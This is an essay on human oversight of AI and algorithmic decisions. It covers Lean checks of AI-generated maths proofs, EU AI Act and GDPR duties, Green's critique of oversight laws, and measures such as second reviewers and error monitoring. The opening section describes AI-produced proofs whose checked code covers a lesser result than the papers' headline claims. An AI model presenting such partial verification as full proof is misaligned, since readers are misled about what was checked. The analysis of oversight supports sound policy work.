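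Xena applies this check to the hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper presents a proof of an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper, so the Lean check does not cover the conjecture itself. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who assumed it did would have been wrong about what the computer had checked.

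A more recent result needs the same care. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that every space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also state that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which the theorem about a single one doesn't cover.

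Checking the statement can itself be a lot of work. Xena describes an AI-generated Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an algebra theorem with a famously long proof. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that the AI had proved the theorem from them, since a serious mistake would probably have made the theorem false. Readers also need to run the code themselves or rely on someone who has. Running the 13 million lines of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic generated took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

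Even so, mathematicians have an advantage over most reviewers, because a correct proof of the right statement settles the matter. Medicine has no axioms from which a computer could prove that a patient has a bleed. A developer could prove in Lean that the triage program recommends an immediate scan for every patient whose estimated risk is above 20%. The proof would be valid, but the program would still recommend that the 82-year-old wait, because her record doesn't list her blood thinners and the program therefore estimates her risk at 14%.

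## What organisations and laws must supply

The nurse in the triage example can overrule the program only if the hospital allows time to question the patient, gives the nurse authority to change the decision and doesn't penalise anyone for using that authority. A better screen can't provide these conditions, so European legislators have placed duties on the organisations that build and use AI systems.

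### What the AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. The provider, the company that supplies the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

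The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has other duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the date as 2 August 2028. The head-scan software would probably belong to this group.

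The duty on automation bias may achieve the least, because a reviewer can be aware of the bias and still have it. In the sample-classification experiment, a warning barely reduced people's errors while they were using the AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) also concludes that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a software company can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many patients each nurse must assess in an hour.

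### When human involvement counts as meaningful

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for consent, contracts and decisions authorised by law.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement were enough to avoid it, a bank could simply pay someone to click "accept". European data protection regulators have therefore said that the involvement must be meaningful. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. According to *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), the court counted the score itself as an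 automated decision because bank employees systematically relied on it, even though an employee formally approved or refused each loan.

The UK has since loosened its version of the rule. According to Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, new provisions in force since 5 February 2026 replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), still has to say when a decision is solely automated. The draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five things that a person should do or have:

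- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision before the organisation applies it. Spot checks are not enough, because nobody reviews the other decisions.

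That position is reasonable as a definition, but it conflicts with the case for selective review. In the earlier example, a hospital got more right answers by sending a reviewer only the 200 least certain scans out of 1,000. Under the draft guidance, the other 800 decisions would probably count as solely automated. Because they use health data, which UK law specially protects, the hospital would need either the patient's explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. To stay within the rules, a hospital might therefore have every scan reviewed and get worse results.

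Regulators have also treated frequent agreement with a system as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its recommendations. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Such a high rate is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show how well the officers judged. Investigators would need to know which recommendations the officers rejected.

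### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" oversight. Green argues that all three approaches depend on an ability to oversee algorithms that people have not been shown to have.

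Much of the evidence concerns people who had full authority to disagree with the algorithm. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They also tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London instead trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were.

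Green also argues that ineffective oversight makes bad systems easier to adopt. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it must not change any.

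The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is stronger than the evidence. In Berger and colleagues' pooled data, reviewers corrected about 45% of wrong recommendations. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. It would be fairer to call human reviewers unreliable, though that still undermines a law that treats the presence of a reviewer as protection. The argument about legitimacy rests on court rulings and official statements. These show that officials defend algorithms by pointing to human oversight, but not how many systems they would have rejected without it.

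### Who takes the blame

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that the two officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but blames the people who chose to buy and sell such a system more.

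Madeleine Elish calls a person in the detective's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and in Elish's comparison, which the EDPS quotes, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. This can happen even when the operator is at fault. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators found that her distraction had prevented timely action, and that Uber's design had not done enough to keep a driver attentive.

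The prospect of blame also affects how reviewers decide. Suppose a hospital disciplines nurses who wrongly overrule the program but excuses those who accept a wrong recommendation. Accepting is then safer for the nurse, even when the patient's symptoms suggest the program is wrong. Barot describes this incentive, and the EDPS notes that operators may hold back from overruling a system because it could later prove to be right.

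*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises the phrase "human in the loop" for similar reasons. It uses "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes a system sound safe by mentioning a person without disclosing what that person achieves. The loop originally described machines such as remotely controlled robots, whose sensors send information to an operator, who sends instructions back. A system that scores loan applications has no such return path, so readers can't tell from the phrase what the employee sees or can change.

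Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person is supposed to have and whether any evidence shows it, which would be useful for a hospital to ask a vendor. They add that a human with no evident effect probably indicates humanwashing. However, an organisation may never have measured the effect, and that seems common. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking, but those answers don't show how many errors the checks catch.

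### Justifying the system first

As an alternative, Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would require a government agency to justify an algorithm before using it in important decisions. Green doesn't propose removing the reviewers and letting algorithms decide alone.

The agency would first rule out uses that violate basic rights no matter how accurate the system is. Green puts police facial recognition in this category. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and use rigorous, transparent tests to judge how trustworthy the algorithm is.

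| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only humans decide; algorithm used only where research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only humans decide; algorithm used only where research shows a benefit |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public to find problems cheaply, then experiments with the professionals who will use the system, then monitoring once it is in use. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

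At present the hospital can install the triage program, name a nurse as the reviewer and assume that the review works. The main change under Green's proposal is that, before using the program on patients, the hospital would need results showing that nurses correct enough of the program's errors without overturning too many of its right answers.

Green does not test whether this process leads to better decisions, so the process itself lacks the kind of evidence it requires of others. A council can approve a bad system, and laboratory results may not carry over to a busy ward or to the next version of the software. Still, even a disappointing experiment would give the hospital information that naming a reviewer does not.

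### What a reviewer provides besides accuracy

Human review may be worth having even if it doesn't reduce errors. Someone who loses a benefit may want a person to consider their circumstances, give a reason and answer for the decision. Green acknowledges philosophers' argument that justice to individuals requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context, and research finding that people experience evaluation by an algorithm as dehumanising. In the survey that the ICO cites, 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

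These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't justify rubber-stamping decisions, which gives the applicant neither consideration nor a reason, or telling the public that the reviewer makes the system safe. If a government keeps human review for the sake of dignity and accepts some extra errors as a result, it should say so.

The right to challenge a decision has a stronger practical case. An applicant who appeals can supply a fact the system never had, such as a missing payslip, so the person hearing the appeal may know more than a routine reviewer would. Green objects that appeals burden people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. That is a reason to make appeals easy and to avoid relying on them alone.

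Defenders of oversight can also reply that its failures come from bad working conditions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide how much help they would get. Advisers could override the program, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to people on welfare, managers set volume targets, and many employees processed the notices without properly reviewing them.

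Neither case shows what well-supported reviewers could do. Green agrees that better design and training could help somewhat, but doubts they could remove the problem, because organisations usually buy an algorithm for tasks it does better than their staff. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that researchers have focused too much on one person and one machine. In Banks's view, oversight also depends on whether reviewers consult colleagues, work with developers and hear from the people affected. The theory is plausible and could explain why a reviewer who does well in a laboratory does badly in an office, but Banks doesn't test it.

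### Measures and their evidence

The EDPS recommends a long list of measures for organisations. Few of them come with test results.

| Measure | What it is meant to prevent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time for each review and limits on workload | Approving cases unread | Pathologists gave the AI more weight under a countdown; no test of workload limits |
| Authority to override without fear of punishment | Accepting to stay out of trouble | Case histories such as Poland's |
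| Training that includes real system failures | Surprise when the system fails | The EDPS cites research in which it reduced automation bias |
| A second reviewer | One person's mistakes and biases | Proposed; depends on the rule for combining answers |
| Planted errors and other attention checks | Falling vigilance | Used in baggage screening; the EDPS gives no results |
| Outside audits and rotating overseers | Reviewers and managers protecting the system | Proposed |
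| Feedback channels for people affected | Errors that reviewers never hear about | Proposed |

The largest experiment on this subject, by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested the influence of the organisation itself. It studied 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce discrimination, some from one that wasn't, and some received none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A company therefore can't expect its reviewers to remove discrimination from a system if its own priorities conflict with fairness, and a second reviewer from the same company may share those priorities.

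Adding a second reviewer can also raise or lower accuracy, depending on how the organisation combines the two reviewers' answers. For example, suppose the software alone gets 900 of 1,000 scans right. The first reviewer overturns 5% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones, and the second, working independently, does so at the same rates.

| Rule | Right answers overturned | Wrong answers corrected | Final number right |
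|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 45 | 30 | 885 |
| Either of two can overturn | 88 | 51 | 863 |
| Both must agree to overturn | 2 | 9 | 907 |

Requiring both to agree gives the most right answers but leaves 91 of the 100 errors uncorrected. Letting either one overturn is better where the errors it catches do much more harm than those it adds. Article 14 takes that approach to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match unless two competent people have separately confirmed it, so either can block it. But the Act allows exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where the rule is legally considered disproportionate, and a false match can do serious harm in those areas.

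The calculation assumes that the reviewers judge independently. The EDPS distinguishes reviewers who judge in parallel, without knowing each other's answers, from a second reviewer who checks the first one's decision. Checking a decision gives the second reviewer another answer to anchor on, and both reviewers may already have seen the software's answer.

### Seeing what no single reviewer can see

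Some failures are invisible to any individual user. Suppose ten nurses each assess 50 patients a month with the triage program, which is wrong in 4% of cases. A software update then raises its error rate to 20% for patients with a particular blood disorder, who make up 5% of patients. In three months, each nurse sees seven or eight of these patients, and the program is wrong about one or two of them. No nurse has much reason to suspect a pattern. The program's overall error rate rises only from 4% to 4.8%, which is easy to dismiss as chance.

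Someone who pools the records and sorts them by type of patient will find 15 errors among 75 patients with the disorder, compared with about three at the old rate. This job belongs to what risk managers call a second line, a team that checks how the reviewers and the system perform over time instead of deciding individual cases.

That team can track how often reviewers override the system, by reviewer and by group of patients or applicants. Green proposes checking overrides for racial disparities, which would reveal the pattern seen among US judges. Override rates are available immediately, but a rise could mean that the software has deteriorated, that the patients have changed or that a new manager encourages dissent. To tell these apart, the team needs confirmed outcomes, including some from cases in which nobody overrode the system.

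A hospital also needs old records. If it keeps logs only for the six-month minimum in Article 26, it can't compare this winter with last winter and may miss a slow decline.

The EDPS warns that sampling finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and can miss groups that are underrepresented in the sample. A random sample of 100 of these patients would include about five with the blood disorder. The team would have to sample that group more heavily, which it can do only if it already suspects that the group matters.

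### Testing whether an organisation complies

A regulator will have to decide whether a hospital's oversight is effective. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two ways to do this. One is a checklist, which an auditor could use to confirm that there is a stop button and that the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. This is cheap, but a hospital could pass every item even if its nurses never catch an error.

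The alternative is to observe reviewers at work and measure whether they detect and correct wrong outputs. This addresses the aim of Article 14 directly. But it requires people who know how to run experiments, and the results from one hospital may not apply to another, or to the same hospital after a system update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by requiring an experiment when a checklist leaves the answer unclear. A hospital that already plants known errors would have some of the necessary data. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* calls for rules that require reviewers to demonstrate they can override a system, and for regular practice without it so their skills do not fade.

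Much will depend on the technical standards that European standards bodies are writing for the AI Act. The European Commission states that if providers follow these standards, regulators will presume that their systems meet the requirements unless someone shows otherwise. This is called a presumption of conformity. If the standard for human oversight requires only training records and a stop button, a provider could gain that presumption without measuring whether a reviewer can catch the system's errors.
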